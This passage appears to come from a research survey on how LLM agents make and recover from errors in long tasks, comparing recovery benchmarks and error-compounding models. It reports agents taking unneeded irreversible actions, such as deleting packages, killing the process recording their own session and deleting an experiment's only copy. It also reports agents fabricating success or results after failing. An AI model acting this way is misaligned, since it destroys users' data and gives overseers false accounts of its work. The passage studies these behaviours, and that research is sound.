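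The *fix window* is the number of steps from the decisive error to lock-in. Its median is one step, even though the median decisive error and median lock-in in the table are about five steps apart. Both figures can be right because the median of the differences need not equal the difference between the medians. For example, three runs might have decisive errors at steps 2, 7 and 20 and lock in at steps 3, 12 and 21. The median error is at step 7 and the median lock-in is at step 12, but the fix windows are 1, 5 and 1 steps, with a median of 1.

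The windows vary widely. Lock-in came at the same step as the decisive error in 39.1% of the failed runs. The window was at least three steps in 43.9% of them, and more than ten in 239 runs (about 20%). The typical agent therefore had few steps in which to correct itself, though a sizeable minority had many.

The first visible sign of an error can come before or after lock-in. In one example, the decisive error came at step 4, lock-in at step 7 and the first sign at step 14. An agent that waited for an error message would have noticed the problem seven steps after lock-in.

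The three points can be far apart, as they were in the run in which an agent built a website outside its repository. The decisive error came at step 2, when a command silently failed to enter the repository. Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at step 6, when the agent, still in the wrong directory, tried to set up a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) and began building the site. The first error message, "not a git repository", came at step 23.

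Yet nothing irreversible had happened by step 6, and the agent could have started again in the right directory. Even at step 23, with all the pages written, it could probably have copied them into the repository with a command or two if it had steps left. The lock-in label means only that the agent did not recover afterwards.

Zhao and colleagues call such errors "empirically unrecoverable" and don't claim that recovery was impossible. Lock-in is therefore a weaker idea than the first fatal step, after which no agent could succeed. Lock-in resembles the point where a web agent enters a loop it never leaves.

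Lock-in may come early partly because agents have little reason to change course before they see a sign of a problem. If the failed command in the git case had printed an error at step 2, the agent might well have corrected itself and avoided lock-in at step 6. The one-step window measures how long these agents stayed on a course that could still lead to a correct repair, not how long a repair remained possible. A warning that arrives after lock-in could still save some runs.

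One could test recoverability directly by restoring the environment to its state just after lock-in, then either letting the agent continue with a hint or handing the run to a stronger agent. Any success would prove that the run was still recoverable. Zhao and colleagues' labels come from reading the records, so the share of locked-in runs that could have been rescued is unknown.

In the 486 failed runs that Qi and colleagues annotated, which cover customer service and software repair, the decisive error often came in the middle or later part of the run. Agents in these tasks spend many steps questioning a customer or reading code before they commit to a course of action, so they have fewer chances to make a decisive mistake early. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that the median of step 7 found in terminal tasks holds for other tasks.

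### Permanent damage in solved runs

An agent can also complete its task and leave damage that nobody can undo. The safety audit by Rahman and colleagues covered both solved and failed runs and included 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In 97% of cases, the agent acknowledged no risk.

One agent deleted the packages installed in its environment. Another killed the process that was recording its own session, and its run still counted as solved. Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when the agent was clearing files or freeing resources so it could continue.

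About 0.3% to 1.2% of solved runs (3 to 14 runs) included an irreversible, destructive action. The true figure could be higher, because the audit began with a keyword search for suspicious actions. A simple pattern search missed 77% of the unsafe actions that the audit identified, probably because whether a command is harmless or disastrous can depend on the directory it runs in.

Irreversible and unrecoverable are different properties. On the Sokoban board above, the winning push is irreversible because it puts the box in a corner, but it is correct because the storage square is there. In the run that wasted too many moves, the agent could have undone every step, but it still ran out of time.

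The agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space still finished its build, so by the benchmark's definition the deletion did not put the goal out of reach. If the goal had also required the experiment's data to survive, the deletion would have been the first fatal step. Benchmark designers can add such conditions, for instance by checking at the end of a run that files outside the project are unchanged. They can't list everything worth protecting, but even a short list would reclassify some of these successes as failures.

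## Measuring whether and how agents recover

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) describes an agent that had to set a spending limit worth 20,000 Chinese yuan in a system that uses US dollars. In one step, the agent requested the currency conversion and set the limit to 20,000 without waiting for the result. Both calls succeeded without a warning. In the next step, the agent noticed that it had entered the amount in yuan instead of dollars and changed the limit to 2,857.14.

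An evaluator can mark three points in such an episode. *Onset* is the step where the error happens. *Recognition* is the first step where the agent shows that it knows something is wrong, by saying so or by acting to correct it. *Repair* is the step where the effect of the error is gone. Here recognition and repair happened in the same step, one step after onset.

Repairing a particular error is a *local recovery*. Completing the task despite having made an error is an *outcome recovery*. An agent that corrects a wrong spending limit but fails the rest of the task has made only a local recovery. If it leaves an error uncorrected and still succeeds because nothing later depends on it, it has made only an outcome recovery.

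### How often and how fast agents repair errors

Duan and colleagues marked these points in ReInBench, their collection of browser and desktop runs. A GPT-5 agent did the browser tasks. Agents built on two Claude models and Kimi K2.5 did the desktop tasks, which involved editing documents and spreadsheets and moving data between applications. The agents repaired 725 of 1,403 error events (51.7%).

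| | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Error events | 1,202 | 201 |
| Repaired | 659 (54.8%) | 66 (32.8%) |
| Median steps from onset to repair | 2 | 3 |
| Longest repair | 78 steps | 48 steps |

The gap between the columns doesn't show that web errors are harder to repair. The two sets used different agents, and the web records contain no screenshots, so annotators had to confirm repairs from text alone and may have missed some.

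Agents typically recognised an error about one step after making it. Among the desktop errors that an agent visibly recognised and then repaired, 73.3% were fixed within two further steps. The remaining repairs could take very long, so an agent that recognised a problem did not always know how to fix it.

The annotators found no recognition point in 172 of the 725 repaired events (24%). Duan and colleagues give the example of an agent that has identified one product as over budget and another as meeting every requirement, yet keeps switching between their pages. It eventually picks the right product without mentioning the loop. A study that counted only announced corrections would miss about a quarter of the repairs in ReInBench.

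Local recovery matters most when agents repair every error. Among 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they repaired all errors, 18.0% where they repaired only some, and 20.6% where they repaired none.

Repairing only some errors may still help, despite the last two figures. A partly repaired run must contain at least two errors, whereas many of the unrepaired runs may contain just one. The partly repaired runs therefore probably involved harder tasks, and a fair comparison would match runs by their number of errors. Repair was neither sufficient nor necessary for success, since two in five fully repaired runs still failed and one in five runs with no repairs succeeded.

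### Errors that come back

Agents often make the same kind of error twice in one run. Duan and colleagues tested whether repairing one error helps an agent repair later ones. They paired each repaired error with every error that began after the repair, which gave 613 pairs. Agents repaired the later error in 76.0% of pairs where it was the same type as the earlier one, such as typing into the wrong field again, and in 47.5% of pairs where the types differed. When agents repaired the later error, the repair took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4% of same-type pairs and 52.5% of different-type pairs.

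Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first repair. They may be right, but every same-type pair begins with a successful repair, so the pairs include only error types that the agent has already fixed on the same task. The second repair might have been just as likely without the first. Comparing the rate of second repairs with the agent's repair rate for the same error type in other runs would help to separate the two explanations.

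Pairing also gives more weight to runs with many repaired errors of the same type. A run with two such errors contributes one pair, while a run with six contributes fifteen. In all of these runs, the agent made the error again after fixing it, so whatever it learned about the repair did not stop the error from recurring.

### Predicting recovery at the onset

Interrupting an agent is wasteful if it will probably fix its own error within two steps. Duan and colleagues built ReCoF to predict, when an error occurs, whether the agent will repair it. ReCoF's input is the task and up to five steps, ending with the error. Several small classifiers, trained on the text and screenshots of past errors, each estimate the chance of recovery. A language model rates how hard the error looks. A formula then combines the classifiers' estimates, weighting them by that rating and by which model is running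 the agent.

The researchers score predictions by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for repaired and unrepaired errors.

| Model running the agent | Asking a language model directly | ReCoF | Unrepaired errors that ReCoF caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 73.5% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9% | 74.2% | 64.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.7% | 73.0% | 58.9% |

About 70% of ReCoF's warnings were correct for each model. Its improvement over simply asking a language model was large only for Kimi. The published percentages imply that the Kimi test contained only 55 errors, 18 of which were not repaired.

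ReCoF was also given human-verified labels of where each error began, which a live system wouldn't have. A monitor would first have to find the error, and the one that Zhao and colleagues tested rarely flagged a failure before lock-in, the point after which no correct recovery was observed. Duan and colleagues tested no interventions, so it is unknown whether acting on ReCoF's predictions would improve the agents' results.

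### Why published recovery rates differ

Published recovery rates range from under 15% to over 70%, largely because researchers count different things. Suppose an evaluator has five runs:

| Run | Errors | Repaired | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | failed |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | solved |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | solved |
| 4 | 0 | – | solved |
| 5 | 0 | – | solved |

A paper could report any of four figures for this agent as "the recovery rate". The agent repaired six of eight errors (75%). It repaired every error in one of the three runs that contained errors (33%), and it solved two of those three runs (67%). One of its four solved runs contained a repaired error (25%).

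The main published figures divide up in the same way:

| Study | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, desktop | repaired errors | all error events | 54.8% |
| Duan and colleagues, web | repaired errors | all error events | 32.8% |
| Li and Cai | wrong steps later repaired | all wrong steps | 18.7% |
| Li and Cai | runs with every error repaired | runs with an error | 14.2% |
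| Rahman and colleagues | solved runs | runs with a marked first mistake | 30.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | runs with a repaired error | solved runs | 71% |

The 71% from Zhao and colleagues covers only successful runs, so it looks far more encouraging than the 30.5% from Rahman and colleagues. Of 610 successful terminal runs, about 433 (71%) contained an error. Another 1,184 runs failed. If every failed run also contained an error, agents solved 433 of the 1,617 runs with errors, or 27%, which is close to 30.5%.

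The 30.5% recovery rate also depends on the denominator, which leaves out the 588 failed runs in which annotators found no single decisive mistake. Since 343 solved runs contained a mistake, the rate implies about 1,125 runs with a marked mistake. Adding the 588 would bring the total to about 1,713 and lower the recovery rate to 20%.

Counting wrong steps instead of whole runs can hide how many runs still contain unrepaired errors. Li and Cai had a model label the errors that the small model Qwen3-8B made on two tool-use benchmarks. Qwen3-8B repaired 19.2% of its wrong steps on one benchmark and 17.5% on the other. But it repaired every error in 18.0% of the faulty runs on the first and in only 3.4% on the second, where errors were much more common. An agent with an independent 50% chance of repairing each error will fully repair only about one in eight runs that contain three errors.

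How a study defines an error affects its results as much as its choice of denominator. Rahman and colleagues found a mistake in about 30% of solved runs, while Zhao and colleagues found one in 71%. Rahman and colleagues define an error narrowly, whereas Zhao and colleagues seem to count any observable mistake. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) instead uses manual labels to separate successful runs in which the agent anticipated the task's main pitfall from those in which it hit the pitfall and then repaired the error. The second kind made up 39–44% of the successes. An agent that made a minor slip elsewhere could still count as having anticipated the pitfall, which may explain part of the difference.

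Runs that end early also lower the recorded recovery rate. Suppose an agent makes ten errors, of which five take 2 steps to repair and the rest take 15. If every run stops 10 steps after the error, the evaluator records a recovery rate of 50% and a median repair time of 2 steps. With no limit, the rate would be 100% and the median 8.5 steps. Duan and colleagues calculate their medians only from errors that agents repaired before the run ended, so those medians don't reflect how long the other errors would have taken to repair.

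An evaluator can reduce this problem by choosing a window, say ten steps, and counting only errors that happened at least that long before the limit. If the agent gives up within the window after an error, that error should still count, because the agent had the chance to recover and didn't take it.

Sometimes a benchmark makes recovery impossible by ending the run. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports tests in which hardware faults corrupted a model's output. Agents recovered from 3.3–25.9% of the resulting malformed tool calls, depending on the model. They never recovered from "token storms", in which the model repeats one fragment of text until it reaches its output limit. The benchmark treats such a turn as making no progress and ends the run, so agents had no chance to recover.

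A generous limit has the opposite effect, since an agent may recover by brute force. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival simulation, an agent using the model mimo-v2.6-pro had 468 requests for a building site rejected before it succeeded with 7. If any eventual success counts as a recovery, this agent recovered, but with about 67 rejections for each success. Reporting the number of attempts alongside the recovery rate would reveal such cases.

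### Feedback and the recognition of errors

In the runs studied by Rahman and colleagues, recovery seems to have depended heavily on feedback from the environment. A model read the agent's reasoning after the first mistake in each run, and in 38.5% of runs it found no acknowledgement that something had gone wrong. Agents usually acknowledged a mistake only after an error message. When nothing was visibly wrong, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

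Agents on software tasks overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved 72% of the runs that contained a mistake. Agents on terminal tasks usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of such runs.

Rahman and colleagues attribute this to feedback. In a software project, a failing test exposes a mistake that the agent's reasoning missed, and a passing test confirms the repair. Terminal tasks often have no such check, so an agent may detect an error without being able to tell whether it has fixed it.

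This is a reasonable explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. The two groups of runs also differ in their tasks, models and scaffolds, and the terminal mistakes may have been harder to repair. The 76% is also uncertain, because some of the software records contain no written reasoning, and an agent that fixes a failing test without comment can look as if it overlooked its mistake.

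Zhao and colleagues compared successful and failed runs on the same terminal benchmark. Visible signs of an error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among the runs with such signs, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. They conclude that acting on a sign of an error matters more than receiving one.

Part of this gap comes from how it was measured. In a failed run, a response counts only if it came before lock-in, but the first visible signal often came after lock-in, so many of these agents had nothing to respond to in time. The comparison is also partly circular, because a run in which the agent responds well to a signal is likely to end up among the successes. The gap is large enough that responding to signals probably does help, but the difference between 92% and 37% exaggerates how much.

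### What agents do after lock-in

Few agents stop when a run is lost. Zhao and colleagues classified each failed run by what the agent mainly did after lock-in.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
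| Runs checks that can't change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents waste the most steps when they repair the wrong problem. The agent detects an error but misdiagnoses it, and each repair looks sensible given the diagnosis. In the sudo case, the agent kept trying other locations to get around a permission problem that probably didn't exist.

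Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how long an agent may spend on a repair. But a strict limit would also stop some slow repairs that would have worked, such as the 78-step one in ReInBench. Prompting the agent to reconsider its diagnosis when a repair runs long would be less risky than ending the run.

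Fabrication was more common than the table suggests, because the table lists only the main behaviour. Agents fabricated success at some point in 26% of failed runs, for example by reporting results they never obtained. In 84% of these cases the fabrication began at or after lock-in, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that it is a response to failure and not a cause. The timing is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because an agent that starts faking a result usually stops trying to produce a real one, so annotators would tend to place lock-in at that step. In some of these runs, an honest attempt might still have succeeded.

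### Planting a fault at a known step

In natural runs, the share of errors an agent repairs depends on the kinds of errors it makes as well as on its ability to recover. A careful agent that makes only subtle errors may repair a smaller share of them than a careless agent that makes many trivial ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known fault at a chosen point and running the same task with and without it. They can then change one thing at a time, such as whether the environment reports the fault.

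*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) did this with six models on 24 tasks, including file management, travel booking and stock trading. In each faulty run, one tool call went wrong once. In the "loud" cases, the agent received an explicit error because the call timed out, the tool was missing or a parameter had a new name. In the "quiet" case, the call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20–60%.

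Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of loud cases and 58.8% of quiet ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable steps in runs with no planted fault, partly because the tasks produce some errors of their own. Subtracting this baseline leaves about 65 percentage points for loud faults and 32 for quiet ones, so an explicit error message roughly doubled a fault's effect on how often agents noticed a problem. A line in the prompt asking agents to check every result made no measurable difference.

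Fault-free runs are just as important for measuring recovery. Kraishan counted a faulty run as recovered if it ended in exactly the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. But two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time, since models don't always act the same way twice. Without this baseline, an evaluator might blame the planted faults for differences that would have arisen anyway. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%. The quiet faults did no clear harm, but they changed only the value the agent saw, whereas an agent's own quiet errors, such as a wrong spending limit, often change the underlying data.

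The test also showed that noticing a fault and reacting to it are separate. Models with extended reasoning noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their counterparts without it, yet changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered at about the same rate.

Even the position of an error message can change what an agent does. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on three kinds of failed tool call:

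- A *transient* error, such as a server that is briefly unavailable, calls for the same request again.
- A *fixable* error, such as an empty field, calls for a corrected request.
- An *unrecoverable* error, such as refused access, means that the agent should stop and tell the user.

When a transient error appeared in the tool's reply, as it normally does, five of the first six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. The same five almost always took the right action when the researchers removed the failed call from the conversation and restated the error in a note attached to the user's request.

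The note had a serious side effect in Llama models. With the failed call left in place, Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors. When the call was removed and a note that retrying would not help was added to the earlier request, it stopped after only 2%. When the researchers kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it, the model stopped every time. The note's wording therefore can't explain the difference between the last two conditions. Natural runs were unlikely to reveal this, because the content of an error and the way it reaches the model normally vary together.

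Woo and colleagues then added the new-message format and rules for detecting failed calls to software that runs models. These additions raised success on explicit errors in ToolMaze, a benchmark with planted tool failures, by 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 points for the larger ones. They made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks.

In a small test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access and write the results to a file. Without the added message, it reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs and wrote a results file in 5, whose contents it must have made up. With the message, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and made up nothing. Telling an agent plainly that it can't succeed therefore seems to prevent at least some fabrication. But because the message states the correct next action, these tests measure how well a model follows advice, not whether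 it could have diagnosed the error alone.

### Starting from a damaged state

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recover from realistic mistakes of the kind agents make themselves, rather than from broken tools. It uses failed desktop runs from 12 agents. Experts found the step that caused each failure and corrected any unrelated earlier mistakes. The resulting benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, has 1,216 cases. Each case replays a run up to a chosen number of steps after the error and then hands it to the agent under test, which sees the earlier steps as its own history and has to finish the task.

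The table shows how often agents finished the task when they took over one, three or five steps after the error. The last column shows how often they acknowledged the error in their first thought.

| Agent | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | Noticed at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 50.3% |
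| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |

All four did worse the later they took over. Because the errors come from a fixed set, this decline can't be due to agents making worse errors late in a run, as it could be in natural runs. Bu and colleagues suggest that the extra steps take the environment further from the goal and fill the history with misleading reasoning. (They also report results for a takeover at zero steps, but describe it in one place as the state right after the error and in another as a state with no error, so the table leaves it out.)

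The two GPT 5.1 rows show why recognition and repair need separate scores. Adding Jedi-7B, a model that turns a planned action into an exact screen position, barely changed how often the agent detected errors but more than doubled the success rate. GPT 5.1 alone often detected an error but could not carry out the repair.

The type of error mattered too. Agents finished the task in 45.4% of cases involving a typing error and 43.1% of those involving the wrong button, but in only 16.7% of cases where the original agent had misunderstood the goal and 12.7% of those where it had worked on the wrong file or range of cells. Some categories are small, but a slip that affects one action seems easier to repair than a mistake that affects everything the agent does afterwards.

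*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) extended this approach to long desktop tasks that span several applications. Six agents, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, resumed their own failed runs up to 25 steps after the error, with no warning that anything was wrong. No agent noticed more than 44.0% of its errors at any of the points where it resumed. The highest rate of finishing the task in at least one of three attempts was 25.5%.

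Agents finished the task only slightly more often when they recognised the error, in 15.6% of attempts on average, compared with 12.2% when they didn't. Hu and colleagues found that agents often identified a problem but left the affected data unchanged or repaired only some of its consequences. In a task that spans several applications, a wrong number in a spreadsheet may already have reached an email and a calendar entry.

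Unlike in GUI-RobustEval, success did not fall steadily with delay. GPT 5.5 finished the task in 20.1% of cases when it took over right after the error and in 25.5% when it took over 20 steps later. These rates don't cover the same set of errors, because a later takeover is possible only if the run continued that long after its error. The number of available states falls from 602 right after the error to 231 after 25 steps.

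Both benchmarks start only from errors that led to failure, so they exclude errors that agents routinely fix in the next step. This probably explains much of the gap between 25.5% here and the 54.8% of desktop errors that agents repaired in ReInBench. Such tests are therefore unsuitable for estimating how often agents recover in ordinary use, but they are better for comparing agents or training methods on the same difficult errors.

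Hu and colleagues compared training on repairs with training on successes, using the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They trained one copy on runs that began with an uncorrected error and ended in a successful repair, and another on the same amount of text from runs that had simply succeeded. On its own earlier failures, the original model noticed 19.9% of errors. Training on successful runs raised this to 23.6%, and training on repairs to 35.2%. The copy trained on repairs also did better on tasks started from scratch, solving 24.5% in at least one of three attempts, compared with 13.8% for the copy trained on successes and 9.2% for the original.

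## Measuring how one error raises the chance of the next

Agents often make errors in streaks. One wrong step may make the next more likely, or both may have the same cause, such as a hard task. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator needs a baseline. The simplest one assumes that errors don't affect each other.

### A constant chance of error

Suppose an agent takes each step correctly with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and a single wrong step makes the run fail. A run of t steps then succeeds with probability p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step run succeeds about 37% of the time.

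To find the longest task the agent can complete with probability s, set p^t = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives t × ln(p) = ln(s), so

H_s = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call H_s the *horizon length*.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
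| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When p is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that short benchmarks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

Real agents break all the assumptions behind this formula. They repair some of their errors, including about half of those in ReInBench. Tasks also differ in difficulty. If accuracy per step is 100% on half the tasks and 98% on the rest, it averages 99%, but 57% of 100-step runs succeed, compared with 37% if accuracy were 99% on every task.

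Accuracy may also fall as a run goes on. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gave GPT-4o puzzles about rearranging a list. It solved 78% of those that needed 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30. With constant accuracy, the second figure would be 0.78³, or 47%. Guo and colleagues propose that the error rate starts at ε₀ and grows by a small amount g with each step, so the chance of m correct steps is at most

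exp(−ε₀m − g × m(m + 1)/2).

They estimate g at about 0.001. At 30 steps, the growth term alone cuts the success rate by 37%. However, they inferred the error rate from the share of puzzles solved instead of measuring it at each step. Longer puzzles are also harder to plan, so the same curve could arise even if the model carried out its thirtieth move as accurately as its first.

### Long tasks with the plan supplied

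Sinha and colleagues removed planning from the test. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The named words served as the plan, and the dictionary contained all the knowledge the model needed.

To separate new errors from inherited ones, the study counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. If the model had reached 43 when the true total was 40, and the next word was worth 5, then 48 counted as correct.

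The researchers tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without writing their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs by turn 15. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half the runs to contain an error. The models were also almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, so the difficulty lay in doing both while keeping a total.

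Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. The growing conversation may have been harder to process, or the models' earlier errors may have caused new ones. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, any decline since the first turn must have come from length. Any further decline when errors were added must have come from those errors, since the length stayed the same.

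Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with a perfect history, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect *self-conditioning*. Much larger models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed nearly perfect with an error-free history but got worse when the history contained errors. Self-conditioning may occur because language models learn to continue patterns in their context, including patterns of wrong answers.

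Qwen3 models with extended reasoning did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, so they presumably added up the words again from the beginning. The result is weaker evidence about agents than it first appears, because an agent in a terminal may have no complete list of the changes it has made and so can't always recalculate from the beginning.

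Simpler remedies were less successful. Prompting Gemma models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning. Asking models to recheck the total every turn had mixed results and filled the context window sooner. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but this method suits a running total because the last answer contains everything needed for the next.

The researchers also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tested could add up more than six. The table shows the 2025 results for leading reasoning models. The last column comes from the constant-accuracy formula.

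| Model | Words added in one turn | Implied steps per error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 540 |

All four have an implied per-step accuracy of at least 99.8%, but their horizons differ by a factor of 18. The implied accuracies are only a rough guide, since a reasoning model can correct a mistake before it answers.

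Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in the failed agent runs that the AgentDebug team had annotated. They found similar behaviour in roughly 20% of failures on general-assistant tasks, 33% on web shopping and 48% on household tasks. They searched for descriptions of repeated mistakes, so these figures measure how common repetition was but not its cause.

### Evidence from newer tests

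No one seems to have repeated the planted-error test in published work on the leading models of late 2026. The closest test of a long, exact procedure is in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026). It required gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from 2025, to compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. The model had to make 196 tool calls in order and carry four large numbers from one call to the next, while the tools did the arithmetic.

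At 99% accuracy per call, only 14% of runs would succeed. Through one provider, the model got the right code in 21 of 34 completed runs (62%), which implies an accuracy of about 99.75% per call. Another 71 runs produced no code because the model looped or stopped early, or the researchers aborted the run. Counting all 71 as failures would lower the success rate to 20% and the implied accuracy to 99.2%.

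The errors did not look independent. In seven long runs, the model skipped the same eight rounds of the procedure (40 to 47), and all seven runs failed. The success rate also fell sharply when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. Hiding the model's history can therefore hurt performance, even though it helped with the running total.

*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests newer models on writing programs that simulate 3D worlds. In the Claude Code scaffold, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored about one-fifth as high on 13-step tasks as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's scores fell much less in the Codex CLI scaffold. Long tasks remain harder for recent models, but scores would fall with length even if errors were independent, so the decline isn't evidence of self-conditioning.

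### A two-state chain for natural runs

Rahman and colleagues measured how errors follow one another in ordinary agent runs. In software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. An error was about 14 times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one in software tasks, and about 11 times as likely in terminal tasks.

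A *two-state Markov chain* turns these figures into predictions. It treats each step as correct or wrong and assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the step before. Let a be the chance of an error after a correct step and b the chance after a wrong step. If w is the long-run share of wrong steps, switches from correct to wrong must be as frequent as switches back:

(1 − w) × a = w × (1 − b), so w = a / (a + 1 − b).

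A streak of errors ends at each step with probability 1 − b, so its average length is 1/(1 − b).

| | Software | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Error after a correct step (a) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Error after a wrong step (b) | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Long-run share of wrong steps (w) | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Average streak of errors | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Average streak if errors were independent | 1.05 steps | 1.13 steps |

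The actual shares of wrong steps were 4.3% in software and 10.9% in terminals, close to the predictions. This match is little evidence that the chain is a good model. In any record, the numbers of switches into and out of error differ by at most one, so the formula will roughly reproduce the share of errors whatever caused them.

The number of runs without any errors is a better test. The software runs averaged 30 steps, so the chain predicts that about 40% (0.97³⁰) would be error-free, but 54% were. For terminal runs, which averaged 31 steps, the chain predicts 18%, but 55% were error-free. Short runs are more likely to be error-free, so variation in run length explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Errors were concentrated in fewer runs than the chain predicts, and the terminal runs with errors averaged 7.5 wrong steps.

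The chain also assigns the same probability to a correct next step after two wrong steps in a row as after twenty, although an agent that has been stuck for twenty steps may be less likely to get out. It uses the same probabilities throughout a run, but the share of root errors fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. The average streak of 2.4 wrong steps is also not the average time to recovery, because an agent can return to correct steps without repairing its error. For example, it may break a file and then correctly read another, leaving the first one broken.

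*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits more detailed chains, in which a run can also end, and tests how well they predict when agents finish. The test data did not contradict the chains for any of the seven agent frameworks it examined. An evaluator should run such a test before using a chain to forecast longer runs.

### Streaks with other causes

Errors can cluster even if no error affects another. Suppose that 55% of terminal runs were easy enough to contain no errors, and that each step in the other 45% had an independent 24% chance of being wrong. This would give about the right total number of errors. A step would be wrong 24% of the time after a wrong step but only 9% after a correct one, because most correct steps would come from the easy runs. An error would appear to make the next one almost three times as likely. The real ratio was 11, so differences between runs can't easily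 explain all of the clustering, but difficult stretches within a run could explain some of the rest.

*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) shows how easily task difficulty can be mistaken for an effect of earlier failure. One software agent solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally difficult, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang attributes the gap to failed attempts that stay in the agent's context, and calculates that they raise the error rate per step from 3.4% to 23.9%, a factor of 7.1.

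However, Yang also reports results for an agent that started each attempt afresh. It solved 33.2% of tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, but would have solved 86.7% within five if the attempts had been independent. This gap is twice as large as the first, even though the agent's context didn't contain its earlier failures. Yang attributes it to the difficulty of the tasks, because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. The same explanation could account for much of the first gap. Yang's model matches the first agent's results almost exactly, but only because one of its parameters was fitted to them.

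Damage to the environment or to earlier work can also produce a streak of errors. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tested models that predict how a program's variables change as it runs. Their accuracy dropped sharply in long programs. In most failures, the model had generated a wrong command, which made every later state wrong. When researchers supplied the correct commands, the models tracked the variables for hundreds of steps.

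*LongDS-Bench* (2026) found many such inherited errors in long data analyses. Among failures specific to long tasks, the most common type was a turn that was correct in itself but used a wrong earlier result. If an evaluator marks all these turns as wrong, one bad calculation looks like a series of bad decisions.

Repeated attempts, like those in run C of the delivery task, also produce streaks. Counting error events instead of wrong steps removes this effect but doesn't explain why the agent kept trying.

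### Editing the history

A researcher can test whether one error causes another by changing only the earlier errors while keeping the task and the position in it fixed. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) did this with long written answers. It first found a strong correlation between earlier and later errors, with only about half of the later items in an answer correct when 15% of the earlier ones were wrong.

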